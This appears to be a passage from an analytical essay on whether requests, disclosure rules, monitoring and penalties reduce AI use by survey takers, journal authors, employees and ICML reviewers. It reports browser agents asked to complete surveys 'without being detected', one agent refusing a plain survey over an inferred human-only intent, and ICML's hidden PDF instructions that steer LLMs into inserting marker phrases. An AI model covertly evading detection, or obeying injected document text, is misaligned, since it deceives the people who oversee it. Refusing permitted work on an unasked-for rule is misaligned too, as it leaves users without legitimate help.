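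The zero is also uncertain. If 5% of all Prolific participants would use AI despite the request, a group of 50 would contain no users about one time in thirteen. The result is therefore compatible with the request stopping everyone or doing little. As in the 2023 experiment, participants saw more than a request. The survey asked them for a promise, though they could decline and carry on, and the consent form for every version told them that the researchers would record what they typed.

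On MTurk, the flagged share was 83.7% for the same survey without any request. Participants on both platforms lived in the United States, had approval ratings above 98%, and received the same pay. But about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or may have been one person with several accounts. Xu and Malkin did not try the request on MTurk. When they disabled copying and pasting there instead, at least 27.5% may still have used an LLM, and many others answered open-ended questions with "yes" or "no".

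The difference between the platforms was nearly 76 percentage points, far larger than the effect of any request in these experiments. Who the participants are and what they have to lose seem to matter much more than a polite request. A request that works on Prolific may do nothing on MTurk, where most participants were apparently interested in little besides the payment.

LLM use also depends on the task. In 2023, about 30% of Prolific workers used an LLM to summarise medical papers. In 2025, only 8% used one for a survey about their own opinions, even though the tools were better and far more people had them. The comparison is rough because the two studies detected use in different ways, but people do have less reason to use a chatbot when they are asked for their own opinions.

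Admitted AI use also differed by platform. All 150 Prolific participants denied using AI, including the few whom Xu and Malkin had flagged, while 38.8% of MTurk participants admitted it. Some of the MTurk participants were probably clicking at random, so their higher rate is little evidence of honesty.

### When an AI agent reads the request

A request can also affect the AI. Xu and Malkin found no sign that any participant had used a browser agent, a program that operates websites on a person's behalf. In February 2026 they tested three such agents, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, by telling each one to fill in the survey. The prompts ranged from a plain instruction to an order to finish "without being detected". They ran each agent 30 times per version.

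| Agent | Completed the plain survey | Completed it when the survey asked for no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The request affected Claude and Perplexity much more than it has affected people in any of these experiments. In the seven surveys that Perplexity's agent did complete, it always chose the option stating that it could not guarantee an answer without AI. Gemini's agent refused even the plain survey because it took the consent form to mean that the researchers wanted human answers, so the request could not make it any less likely to take part.

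The written rule here works through the tool, so an agent may stop even if the participant never reads the instructions or doesn't care about them. This happens only if the agent sees the rule, and someone who copies single questions into a chatbot leaves it out. The effect also depends on how each developer has trained its models, as the difference between Claude and Perplexity shows. The researchers did not test prompts that ordered an agent to lie about being an AI. The request is still worth including in surveys, since it takes one sentence. An employer or a teacher could perhaps get a similar effect by putting the rule in the assignment, where an agent will see it.

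### Journals that require disclosure

Academic journals mostly permit AI and ask authors to disclose it. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 highly cited journals and 5.2 million papers published in them between January 2021 and June 2025. They estimated how much of the text was AI-written by comparing the adjectives in the papers' abstracts with those typical of human and of AI writing. This method gives an estimate for a large group of papers but can't identify which ones used AI.

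AI text grew at about the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy, with no statistically significant difference in monthly growth. He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to restrain AI use, but their own count of the policies undermines that conclusion.

| Journal's policy on authors' use of AI, January 2025 | Journals |
|---|---|
| Permitted, with mandatory disclosure | 3,556 |
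| No policy found | 1,529 |
| Prohibited | 27 |
| Permitted, without mandatory disclosure | 2 |

Only 27 journals, about one in 190, banned AI. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. Most of the growth in AI text therefore broke no ban, and a policy that allows AI use can hardly be faulted for not reducing it. Such a policy might even encourage AI use by reassuring authors who were unsure whether it was allowed. The 27 journals with a ban would have made a more relevant comparison, but He and Bu thought there were too few to analyse separately and grouped them with the journals that required disclosure.

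Another problem is that He and Bu recorded which journals had a policy in January 2025 but not when each adopted it. A journal that introduced its policy in December 2024 counts as having one throughout, although almost all of its papers in the study came out earlier. If policies lowered the share of AI text by 4 percentage points, but half of the papers in the policy group predated their journal's policy, the measured difference would be about 2 points. Some journals in the group without policies also adopted them during 2025, which would shrink the difference further.

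The very large number of papers doesn't make up for this. He and Bu's test compares monthly growth rates, and four and a half years provide only 53 of them for each group. Authors also often write a paper before they know which journal will take it, and may send it to several in turn, so one journal's policy has little chance to affect the writing. He and Bu acknowledge the missing dates and write that their results "do not necessarily imply that the policies are ineffective", which is a fairer summary than their title.

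Most of these journals require authors to disclose AI use, but few papers contain a disclosure. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They estimate that by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

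These figures don't measure the share of authors who broke the rule, because the 75,172 papers include many whose authors used no AI and others in journals that had no policy when the paper came out. The researchers report disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals want them just before the references or in the submission system, so the researchers may have missed some. Other counts are higher. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found disclosures in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%), and nearly half of the 51 came from a single journal.

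Comparing journals with and without a policy is more useful, because the policies were meant to get authors to disclose. About 70% of all the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in those journals. If papers are spread across the two groups roughly as journals are, we would expect about that share even if the policies made no difference to disclosure. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Seventy-six papers are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the unknown dates make this comparison less certain too, but it offers little sign that publishing a disclosure rule leads authors to disclose.

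### What authors declare when a journal asks them

From April 2024, the BMJ Group, which publishes medical journals, required authors to answer questions about AI use when they submitted a manuscript. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%), and 87% of those authors said they had used it to improve their writing.

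This rate is more than ten times as high as even the latest figure from He and Bu. Authors who are asked directly about AI use can't overlook the rule, and they would have to give a false answer to leave it out. But the BMJ figure covers submitted biomedical manuscripts, while He and Bu looked at published papers from every field. Authors may also have told BMJ's editors about AI use that never appeared in print. The gap is large enough that asking probably helps, but only a trial could establish how much. A publisher could run one cheaply by adding the question to the submission forms of a random selection of its journals.

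AlFayyad and colleagues suspect that many authors still did not declare their use of AI, because between 28% and 76% of researchers say in surveys that they use it. But those surveys asked about research in general, and someone who uses a chatbot every week may not have used it for the manuscript in question. The surveys therefore don't show what share of manuscripts involved AI use that should have been declared, and the compliance rate depends heavily on that figure. If it was 10%, more than half of those authors declared their use, but if it was 30%, fewer than one in five did.

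Some authors may not have known what to declare. BMJ's policy page, *AI use*, defines AI to include machine learning, natural-language processing and "any other similar or equivalent technologies", which seems to cover an ordinary grammar checker. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many other journals exempt grammar and spelling checks but not revising or editing. An author who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar and gets back a smoother paragraph could honestly put that in either category.

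Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI and owns a company that edits their papers, described why some don't disclose their AI use in The Scholarly Kitchen in January 2026. One researcher told Staiman that they didn't report AI use if they could have done the task themselves. Others feared that an editor or reviewer would hold a disclosure against them, and some knew that publishers rarely check. Staiman's company has also seen a surge in requests to remove traces of AI from manuscripts. These are anecdotes from someone with a business interest, but they fit the low disclosure rates. They also suggest that a disclosure rule can lead authors to hide their AI use better instead of reporting it.

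At the JAMA Network, another group of medical journals, authors and reviewers have had to answer questions about AI use since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found that authors declared it in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, which could reflect more honesty, more AI use or both. Among reviewers, declared use was below 1% at every journal. The researchers suggest that this may be because the guidance forbade reviewers to use AI. Unlike authors, reviewers who declared AI use would have been admitting that they broke a rule.

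Journals have recently moved in opposite directions. In November 2026, Jackson, Williams and colleagues announced in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that every paper in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal must now carry an explicit statement on AI, and that there should be no "penalty" for using it. JAMA has become stricter. Under its guidance, which RheumNow summarised in August in *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors should no longer use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor. In data from Perlis and colleagues, these were more likely than research papers to come with a declaration of AI use. If declarations in letters now fall, the journals would have to examine the letters themselves to find out whether the ban has worked or authors have simply stopped admitting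 to AI use.

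## Deterrence: how likely, how heavy and how fast the penalty is

Deterrence theory tries to explain why a threat, such as the monitoring warning in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, might make people comply. It assumes that people compare what they would gain by breaking a rule with the punishment they expect. Their choice then depends on how likely (certainty), how heavy (severity) and how fast (celerity) they believe the punishment would be.

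The eighteenth-century Italian writer Cesare Beccaria set out much of the theory in *Of Crimes and Punishments*. He thought a punishment was heavy enough if it outweighed what the offender hoped to gain, after allowing for how certain the punishment was. He also wanted punishment to come quickly, so that anyone tempted by a crime would immediately think of the penalty. Two centuries later, the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, which people make if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things, so the theory is easy to apply to office workers.

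Researchers began applying deterrence theory to information security in the 1980s. For *Effective IS Security* (1990), Detmar Straub surveyed 1,211 randomly selected organisations and found less computer abuse in those with deterrent procedures and preventive security software. But organisations can report only the abuse they know about, and the software alone may explain part of the difference. For *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (2009), D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. In their model, people who know about a company's policies, training and monitoring expect likelier and heavier punishment, which makes them less inclined to misuse the company's systems. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), the psychologist Tom Tyler likewise says people respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly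 from the real one.

### The decision rule

In a simple version of the theory, a person refrains from breaking a rule when

*p* × *S* + *m* > *B*

Here *p* is the perceived chance of punishment, *S* is its perceived cost, *m* is the moral and social cost of the act even if no punishment follows, and *B* is the benefit. The speed of punishment has no separate term, but delay makes *S* smaller, because a penalty a year away usually worries people less than one tomorrow.

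Suppose an employee can save work worth 50 units by pasting a client's file into a chatbot. They think there is a 1% chance of a punishment as bad as losing 2,000 units, and they see nothing wrong with pasting the file, so *m* is 0. The expected penalty is 1% of 2,000, or 20, which is less than 50, so they paste it. A fivefold increase in either the perceived chance, to 5%, or the punishment, to 10,000, would raise the expected penalty to 100, and the employee would refrain. The employer could instead persuade the employee that pasting the file wrongs the client, and any *m* above 30 would be enough.

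Raising the expected penalty changes the behaviour only of people whose benefit lies between the old penalty and the new one. Among 100 hypothetical employees who feel no guilt, 40 would gain 10 from pasting a file, 40 would gain 50 and 20 would gain 150. An expected penalty of 20 stops the first 40, and a penalty of 100 stops 80. Raising it from 100 to 140 stops nobody else. A study could therefore find that a harsher penalty made no difference even if everyone followed the decision rule exactly.

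### Why certainty might count for more

In criminology, the evidence that more certain punishment deters crime is much better than the evidence that harsher punishment does. Durlauf and Nagin report very substantial evidence for the former and little evidence that harsher punishment has a strong effect. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013) found consistent evidence that changes in police presence deter crime, but at most a modest effect from lengthening already long prison sentences. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) makes the same point more bluntly, but it draws on another of Nagin's essays, so it isn't independent confirmation.

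We can learn little from this evidence about the light penalties that most AI rules carry. Adding two years to a ten-year sentence is very different from suspending an account instead of issuing a warning, and Nagin lists the effect of shorter prison sentences among the questions that still need research.

The decision rule multiplies *p* by *S*, so it gives no reason to favour certainty over severity. If the two were interchangeable, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily, because detection costs money and threats are nearly free. Becker derived this result for risk-neutral offenders, and thought the savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them. An employer that threatens dismissal in its AI policy but never checks for violations has adopted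 much the same strategy, perhaps unintentionally.

We need a further assumption to explain why certainty matters more. One candidate is discounting, the tendency to give less weight to costs further in the future. Punishments often become heavier by lasting longer, and the extra time comes at the end. If each month of a suspension counts for 80% as much as the month before, a five-month suspension seems only about 3.4 times as bad as a one-month suspension. But discounting can't explain why certainty matters more when the heavier penalty is a larger fine due on the same day.

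Another possible explanation is people's attitude to risk. Someone neutral about risk would see no difference between a 5% chance of losing 2,000 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000. Someone who likes risk would prefer the 1% chance, because losing 10,000 feels less than five times as bad to them as losing 2,000, so certainty deters them more than severity does. But for an employee with a mortgage, losing a job may feel far more than five times as bad as a formal warning, and severity would then matter more. Becker inferred that offenders like risk from the finding that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect on crime, so that finding can't also be evidence for this explanation.

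People may also not believe in rare penalties. Beccaria thought that the hope of escaping even a severe punishment could dispel the fear of it, especially when people saw others go unpunished. Their own experience would often support that hope. If each paste carries a real 1% chance of punishment, an employee who pastes 50 files has about a 60% chance of never being punished, and may conclude that the threat is empty.

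In another essay, *Deterrence*, Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of what follows. This suggests that much of the harm to the employee may also come from being caught. If embarrassment and lost trust account for 1,500 of the employee's 2,000, and the formal penalty for only 500, then making the formal penalty five times as heavy raises the total only to 4,000.

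The table applies each assumption to the employee with the client's file, who refrains only if the expected penalty is above 50.

| Assumption | Expected penalty if *p* rises fivefold | Expected penalty if the punishment becomes five times as heavy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the decision rule | 100 | 100 |
| Discounting: the punishment lasts five months instead of one | 100 | 67 |
| Liking for risk: the felt cost grows with the square root of the penalty | 100 | 45 |
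| Disbelief: any chance below 2% counts as zero | 100 | 0 |
| Detection itself accounts for three-quarters of the cost | 100 | 40 |

A heavier penalty can also make punishment less likely. Beccaria warned that people stop enforcing laws that are too cruel. A manager who would have to dismiss a good employee over one pasted file may ignore the violation.

### Surveys that seem to contradict each other

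Surveys of employees don't show the clear pattern that criminologists describe. D'Arcy and colleagues found that the perceived severity of punishment reduced the intention to misuse company systems more than its perceived certainty did. By contrast, Herath and Rao found in *Encouraging information security behaviors in organizations* (2009) that employees were more willing to comply if they thought detection more likely, but less willing if they expected harsher penalties. Kaur, Madhuvarshi and colleagues repeated the study with 224 members of Generation Z in *The Role of Penalties, Pressures and Perceived Effectiveness* (2024). Neither certainty nor severity had a significant effect, but social pressure did.

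Li, Zhang and Sarathy reported in *Understanding the Compliance with the Internet Use Policy from a Criminology Perspective* (2009) that employees' personal norms against internet abuse altered the effect of formal sanctions, the penalties an organisation imposes. Their fuller 2010 study, which Jiang and colleagues summarise in their *Online Appendix*, found that harsh sanctions raised the intention to comply only among employees with very weak norms and lowered it among the rest.

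In the decision rule, a heavy penalty may reduce *m* while it increases *S*. Suppose an employee would gain 50 by breaking the rule, but faces an expected penalty of 20 and a moral cost, *m*, of 40. The total of 60 exceeds the benefit, so the employee complies. The company then raises the expected penalty to 30, but the employee resents the threat and now feels a moral cost of only 10. The total falls to 40 and the employee breaks the rule. However, Li and colleagues surveyed people at one point in time, and the same pattern would appear if companies had introduced harsh penalties because their staff were already ignoring the rules.

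Several other studies found that penalties had no effect. Liao and colleagues (2009) found no effect of certainty or severity on internet misuse. Lowry and colleagues (2015) found no effect of certainty, severity or speed on employees' computer abuse in reaction to their employer. Silic and colleagues (2017) studied the use of unapproved software and services, the closest of these topics to unapproved AI tools. They found that neither formal sanctions nor informal ones, such as colleagues' disapproval, reduced people's intention to use such tools. In other studies, sanctions had no effect once researchers accounted for people's excuses or, in Son's 2011 study, for whether people saw the rules as legitimate.

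Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers held constant. The table compares the simple correlations collected in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) with each study's conclusion. A positive number means people who expected likelier or heavier punishment were more inclined to follow the rules.

| Study | Respondents | Severity | Certainty | Conclusion after allowing for other factors |
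|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Arcy and colleagues (2009) | 269 | 0.33 | 0.26 | Severity matters more |
| Herath and Rao (2009) | 312 | 0.25 | 0.32 | Certainty helps, severity harms |
| Li and colleagues (2010) | 246 | 0.17 | 0.26 | Certainty helps, severity harms except where norms are very weak |
| Liao and colleagues (2009) | 205 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Neither matters |
| Son (2011) | 602 | 0.15 | 0.26 | Neither matters |

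All ten correlations are positive, including the one for severity in Herath and Rao's study. Employees who expected harsher punishment tended to be more willing to comply. The negative effect appeared only when Herath and Rao compared employees with similar views on detection, social pressure and other matters, so it is weak evidence that tougher penalties would reduce compliance.

Either column could be the right one. If conscientious people both expect punishment and follow rules, researchers should control for conscientiousness. But if the threat of punishment works by persuading people that their colleagues are complying, controlling for what people think their colleagues do will hide the threat's effect. Chen and colleagues (2018) found something similar in a survey, where the severity of punishment had no direct effect on people's intention to comply but did have an indirect effect,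 through their confidence that they could comply and their beliefs about what others did.

Some of the null results hold even in the simple correlations. These correlations were all below 0.1 in size in Lowry and colleagues' study and in Moody and colleagues' (2018) survey of 274 people in Finland.

Under the decision rule, we would also expect groups to respond differently to penalties. People whose moral objection to breaking the rule already outweighs the benefit will comply whatever the penalty. Jaeger and colleagues (2021) found that employees with a favourable attitude to complying acted mainly on their personal norms. The threat of sanctions mattered for those who disliked the rules but followed them anyway, and severity affected them more than certainty. A survey of mostly willing employees could easily miss the effect of sanctions.

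Most of these models also add the effects of certainty and severity, whereas the theory multiplies them. If respondents think detection is almost impossible, they have little reason to care how harsh the penalty is. Ugrin and Pearson (2013) found that threats of dismissal and detection systems each deterred employees from viewing pornography or shopping at work. To deter personal email and social networking, which probably seem more normal, an employer needed both, along with active enforcement. Asking a chatbot for help with a memo is presumably closer to the second group.

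### What the pooled results show

Trang and Brendel pooled 35 studies from 2003 to 2018, with 10,547 responses in all. They corrected the correlations for unreliable questionnaires, which raises them somewhat.

| Expected punishment | Studies | Correlation with compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of formal sanctions | 33 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Certainty of informal sanctions | 4 | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
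| Severity of formal sanctions | 28 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Severity of informal sanctions | 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Celerity | 4 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |

Certainty has a slightly higher figure than severity, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Celerity, or speed, has the lowest figure, which comes from only four studies. One argument is that speed should matter less than Beccaria thought, because waiting for a punishment can be as unpleasant as the punishment itself.

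The correlations also vary widely between settings. Trang and Brendel estimate that the true correlation for formal severity lies between 0.04 and 0.54 in 80% of settings. Chance and measurement error account for only about a tenth of the variation between studies, so Trang and Brendel looked for conditions under which deterrence predicts compliance better.

| Comparison | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
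| Non-malicious / at least partly malicious acts | 0.24 / 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.30 |
| Countries with low / high power distance | 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.29 / 0.56 |
| Countries with low / high uncertainty avoidance | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.45 |
| Studies of compliance / violations | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.27 |

Power distance is how far people in a country accept that power is shared unequally, and uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity. Only the difference in severity is statistically significant at the usual level in the first row, and only the difference in certainty is significant in the other three rows.

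Trang and Brendel's conclusion that deterrence works better against malicious acts holds only for the severity of the penalty. Certainty of punishment had a moderate correlation of 0.36 for ordinary, well-meant violations, which probably include most unapproved AI use at work. The malicious group is also milder than it sounds, because only one of its studies concerned a wholly malicious act.

The cultural difference in certainty is the largest in the table, but it is based on eight studies from countries with high power distance. Three of these, from China, Taiwan and South Korea, had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. The countries also differ in labour law, in how closely employers monitor staff, and in how willing people are to admit breaking rules in a survey, so the result doesn't establish that culture is the cause. It is still a reason not to assume that American findings apply in South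 Korea.

Trang and Brendel pooled correlations between people's beliefs about sanctions and, mostly, their stated intentions. They write that sanctions have an "effect", but they deliberately excluded the effects of threats that researchers had varied experimentally. They found no significant difference between scenario studies and studies that asked people about their own workplace, and concluded that both methods work equally well. However, the workplace studies also rely largely on self-reports, so the two methods could agree because they share a bias.

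### Whether the field has misread the theory

Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2022), in *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*, blame some of the confusion on information systems researchers, who they argue borrowed the theory from criminology without examining eight of its assumptions. They reviewed 84 articles, 67 of which tested whether punishment deters. Of these 67, 26 supported the theory, 27 partly supported it and 14 did not.

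Several of these assumptions concern what people know and expect. Surveys tend to ask employees whether their company has rules on computer use, but not what those rules forbid. They also ask whether punishment would be "severe" without saying what the punishment is, so one respondent may be thinking of an awkward conversation and another of dismissal. If a company has never punished anyone for using public Wi-Fi, its employees have had no chance to learn to fear punishment for it. Siponen and colleagues say that such a company has not fully applied deterrence, so if deterrence fails there, that doesn't count against the theory.

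They also stress that people need to see a punishment as justified. Employees who can't see how a weak password harms anyone may regard a penalty for it as unfair, and an unfair penalty can backfire. In one case study, a United Nations medical research centre responded to a computer crime with excessive controls. Employees who had no part in the crime felt alienated, and most of the centre's research projects finished late and over budget.

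Much of this criticism is fair, especially of survey wording, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Counting significant results makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is. If the real correlation between expected punishment and compliance were 0.1 after allowing for other factors, a survey of 250 people would find a statistically significant effect only about a third of the time, so most such surveys would fail to support a true theory. But journals may be less likely to publish null results, so the count could also overstate support for the theory.

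Siponen and colleagues' evidence that penalties can backfire is weaker than the rest. They say Herath and Rao found that compliance falls as the perceived severity of penalties rises, but the simple correlation between the two was positive. None of the 84 articles reported a study designed to test for backfiring.

A supporter of deterrence theory could excuse any failure by saying the company hadn't fully applied deterrence. Measuring whether employees expect punishment prevents this. If those who expect it break a rule as often as those who don't, deterrence has failed for that rule, whatever the company did.

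It also doesn't matter much whether researchers follow deterrence theory as its founders understood it. Willison, Lowry and Paternoster (*A Tale of Two Deterrents*, 2018) object that criminologists built the theory to explain crime, and that researchers need to rework it before applying it to everyday rule-breaking. Siponen and colleagues reply that a theory, like a drug, may turn out to work on problems it wasn't designed for. They have the better argument here, since Trang and Brendel's results for the certainty of a penalty are at least as strong for non-malicious acts as for malicious ones.

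Siponen and colleagues suggest that deterrence depends on how serious people think a violation is, which varies by workplace. A careless act that a university would ignore may be a serious matter at a bank or in a navy. A 2021 study by Li and colleagues fits this. Neither the certainty nor the severity of penalties had much effect on personal internet use at work, probably because employees didn't expect serious consequences for something so common, even if the company noticed. AI use that seems normal to everyone in an office may be just as hard to deter.

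### Who learns from a penalty, and what they do next

Siponen and colleagues criticize researchers for failing to distinguish specific deterrence, which works on people who have been punished themselves, from general deterrence, which works on people who see or hear about others being punished. When ICML rejects the submissions of a reviewer who broke its AI policy, that reviewer may behave differently next year, but the rejection deters other reviewers only if they find out about it. This is a problem for AI developers, because users normally don't see when someone else's account is closed.

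The decision rule applies in both cases because it depends only on what people expect, not on how they came to expect it. But an organisation has to know which kind of deterrence it is relying on. If most of the effect comes from personal experience, it has to catch a large share of violators. If stories about others are enough, it can catch a few and publicise the cases. Researchers rarely ask survey respondents whether they have been punished before. Aurigemma and Mattson (2017) did, in a survey of 239 employees of a large government organisation, and analysed those with and without such experience separately. They proposed that mixing the two groups was one reason for the field's inconsistent results. Field studies with usage logs can separate the two effects better than surveys can.

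Willison and colleagues distinguish absolute deterrence, in which fear of punishment keeps someone from ever committing an act, from restrictive deterrence, in which someone commits it less often to lower the risk of punishment. A review by Megasari, Warsono and Koeswandana (2025), *Absolute Versus Restrictive Deterrence on Information Security Policy Compliance Behavior in Organizations*, found that research on deterrence in information security was still at an early stage.

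The measured effect of a warning can depend on whether a study counts the people who break a rule or the number of violations. Suppose ten employees each paste ten client files a week into a chatbot. After a warning, two of them stop and the other eight cut back to three files each. The number of people breaking the rule falls by 20%, but the number of pasted files falls from 100 to 24, or by 76%. A survey on whether people would ever paste a client's file would miss most of the improvement. Cutting back is less reassuring when a single violation could be disastrous, as with designing a weapon.

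People who cut back to lower their risk of a penalty have a reason to cut the most detectable uses first. If the company logs large uploads, an employee might stop pasting whole contracts and paste a few paragraphs at a time instead. Logged uploads would then fall by more than the total amount of text pasted.

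## Monitoring and penalties in practice

A few studies have recorded what employees do after a warning, mostly by counting visits to websites unrelated to work. Universities, a conference and the courts have since provided similar evidence about AI. Most of this evidence measures the combined effect of a rule, monitoring and punishment, and very little isolates the effect of the penalty.

### Two reminders at one company

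Shepherd and Mejias (2016), in *Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders*, analysed the web logs of 200 accounting, finance and human resources staff at a service company in the American Midwest. One Tuesday, when the staff logged on, a notice reminded them that the company's systems were for business purposes only. About a year later, almost exactly the same group saw a harsher notice. It said that the IT department had been tracking an increase in web activity, that company policy prohibited personal use, and that the company could restrict or revoke the computing privileges of people who abused the policy.

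Each time, the researchers looked at the sites staff visited between 9 and 11 on four Thursday mornings, one before the notice and three after. The table gives visits to non-work sites as a share of all visits that were clearly for work or clearly not.

| Reminder | Thursday before | 2 days after | 9 days after | 16 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 55% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Severe | 72% | 39% | 50% | 59% |

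The mild reminder lowered the share of non-work use by 12 percentage points, but the effect was gone a week later. The severe reminder lowered it by 33 points, and 13 points of that reduction remained at the last reading. Shepherd and Mejias stress that this effect lasted into the third week, but it was shrinking by about 10 points a week and at that pace would have disappeared within two more weeks. They also write that non-work use stayed lower after the severe reminder than after the mild one, but at their last reading it was 59% after the severe reminder and 57% after the mild one.

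Everyone received both notices, so the study had no control group. Each baseline comes from a single morning. If staff happened to shop more than usual on the morning that produced the 72%, some of the later fall would have happened anyway. The study's tiny p-values do little to rule this out, because they treat about 17,000 site visits in each stage as independent when only 200 people made them. The 33-point fall is probably too large to be ordinary variation between mornings, but the 12-point fall could be ordinary variation, since the share then rose by 17 points in a week when nothing happened.

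The harsher notice mentioned both monitoring and a penalty, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered. The penalty was fairly light, similar to the loss of access that AI developers threaten, so most of the effect may have come from telling staff that somebody was looking at the logs. The logs also didn't capture any use that staff moved to their own phones.

### What wears off and what doesn't

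Monitoring also seems to lose its effect. In *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees’ Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2024) studied internet monitoring in a field quasi-experiment, a real-world comparison without random assignment. At first, monitoring reduced personal browsing, apparently by making employees more worried about sanctions and their privacy. It also made them less willing to help beyond what their jobs required. Four months later, the effect on browsing had not lasted, but employees were still less helpful towards the organisation.

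One plausible reason for the fading is that employees who see nobody get into trouble for months start to think the threat is empty. This would not reduce their resentment, because they are still being monitored.

If that explanation is right, an employer could sustain the effect only by acting on what it sees. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) studied an employer that punished some of its staff, and found that the behaviour of others also changed, which is known as general deterrence. The change lasted throughout the three months they observed. But they had no control group, so anything else that happened at the firm in those months could have contributed. Three months is also too short to settle whether the effect of punishment lasts longer than that of monitoring alone, since Jiang and colleagues found that monitoring lost its effect at four months.

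These studies concern personal browsing, which benefits only the employee. Unapproved AI use often gets the employer's own work done faster, so managers may be less willing to punish it and staff may be slower to expect punishment. If an employer checks its logs a week after announcing an AI rule, it is probably seeing the rule's strongest effect.

### Hidden marks in conference papers

ICML reviewers who broke the ban on LLMs could have their own papers rejected, a harsher penalty than losing computing privileges. The organisers tried to catch violators by hiding instructions in each PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any LLM to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never write both by accident, and a person checked every flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even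 one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

The marks revealed LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 had to review in order to submit their own work, and the conference rejected 497 of their papers. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews under the ban, so the marks flagged 1.5% of them. This is a minimum for the share that broke the ban, because the marks missed any reviewer who reworded the model's text, or who questioned a chatbot about the paper and then wrote the review themselves. Reviewers could also remove the hidden instructions, which were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and some models ignored the instructions.

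In July 2026, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers, excluding those the conference had already caught. Of the 732 respondents who had worked under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM. If they were typical of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, about 2,400 broke it without being caught, and the marks exposed about one violator in six. The chance of detection was even lower if some respondents hid their LLM use.

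Unlike these counts, the random comparison that ICML had planned measures the ban's effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of these reviewers were willing to accept either policy, and all of their assigned papers allowed LLM use. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

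Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The difference is 12.8 percentage points, though allowing for chance it is probably between about 7 and 19. The ban therefore reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI from 64.6% to 51.8%, or by a fifth. A direct request reduced estimated LLM use among Prolific workers by a similar proportion, a quarter, but that study compared the request with no instruction, while this one compared the ban with a rule that allowed some uses.

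The three ways of measuring LLM use at ICML give wildly different answers.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the hidden marks flagged | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Only the bottom row compares randomly assigned groups. The other two gaps partly reflect reviewers' own choice of policy, and reviewers who hid their LLM use under the ban probably also widened the survey's 69-point gap.

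Pangram makes mistakes, and these would normally make the ban look weaker than it was. If the program recognises a share *s* of the reviews that involved AI and wrongly flags a share *e* of those that didn't, then

measured difference = (*s* − *e*) × true difference

If, for example, *s* were 90% and *e* were 10%, a measured difference of 12.8 points would imply a true difference of 16 points. But as in the experiment on Prolific, the measured difference would be too large if people under the ban disguised AI text more carefully than people not under it.

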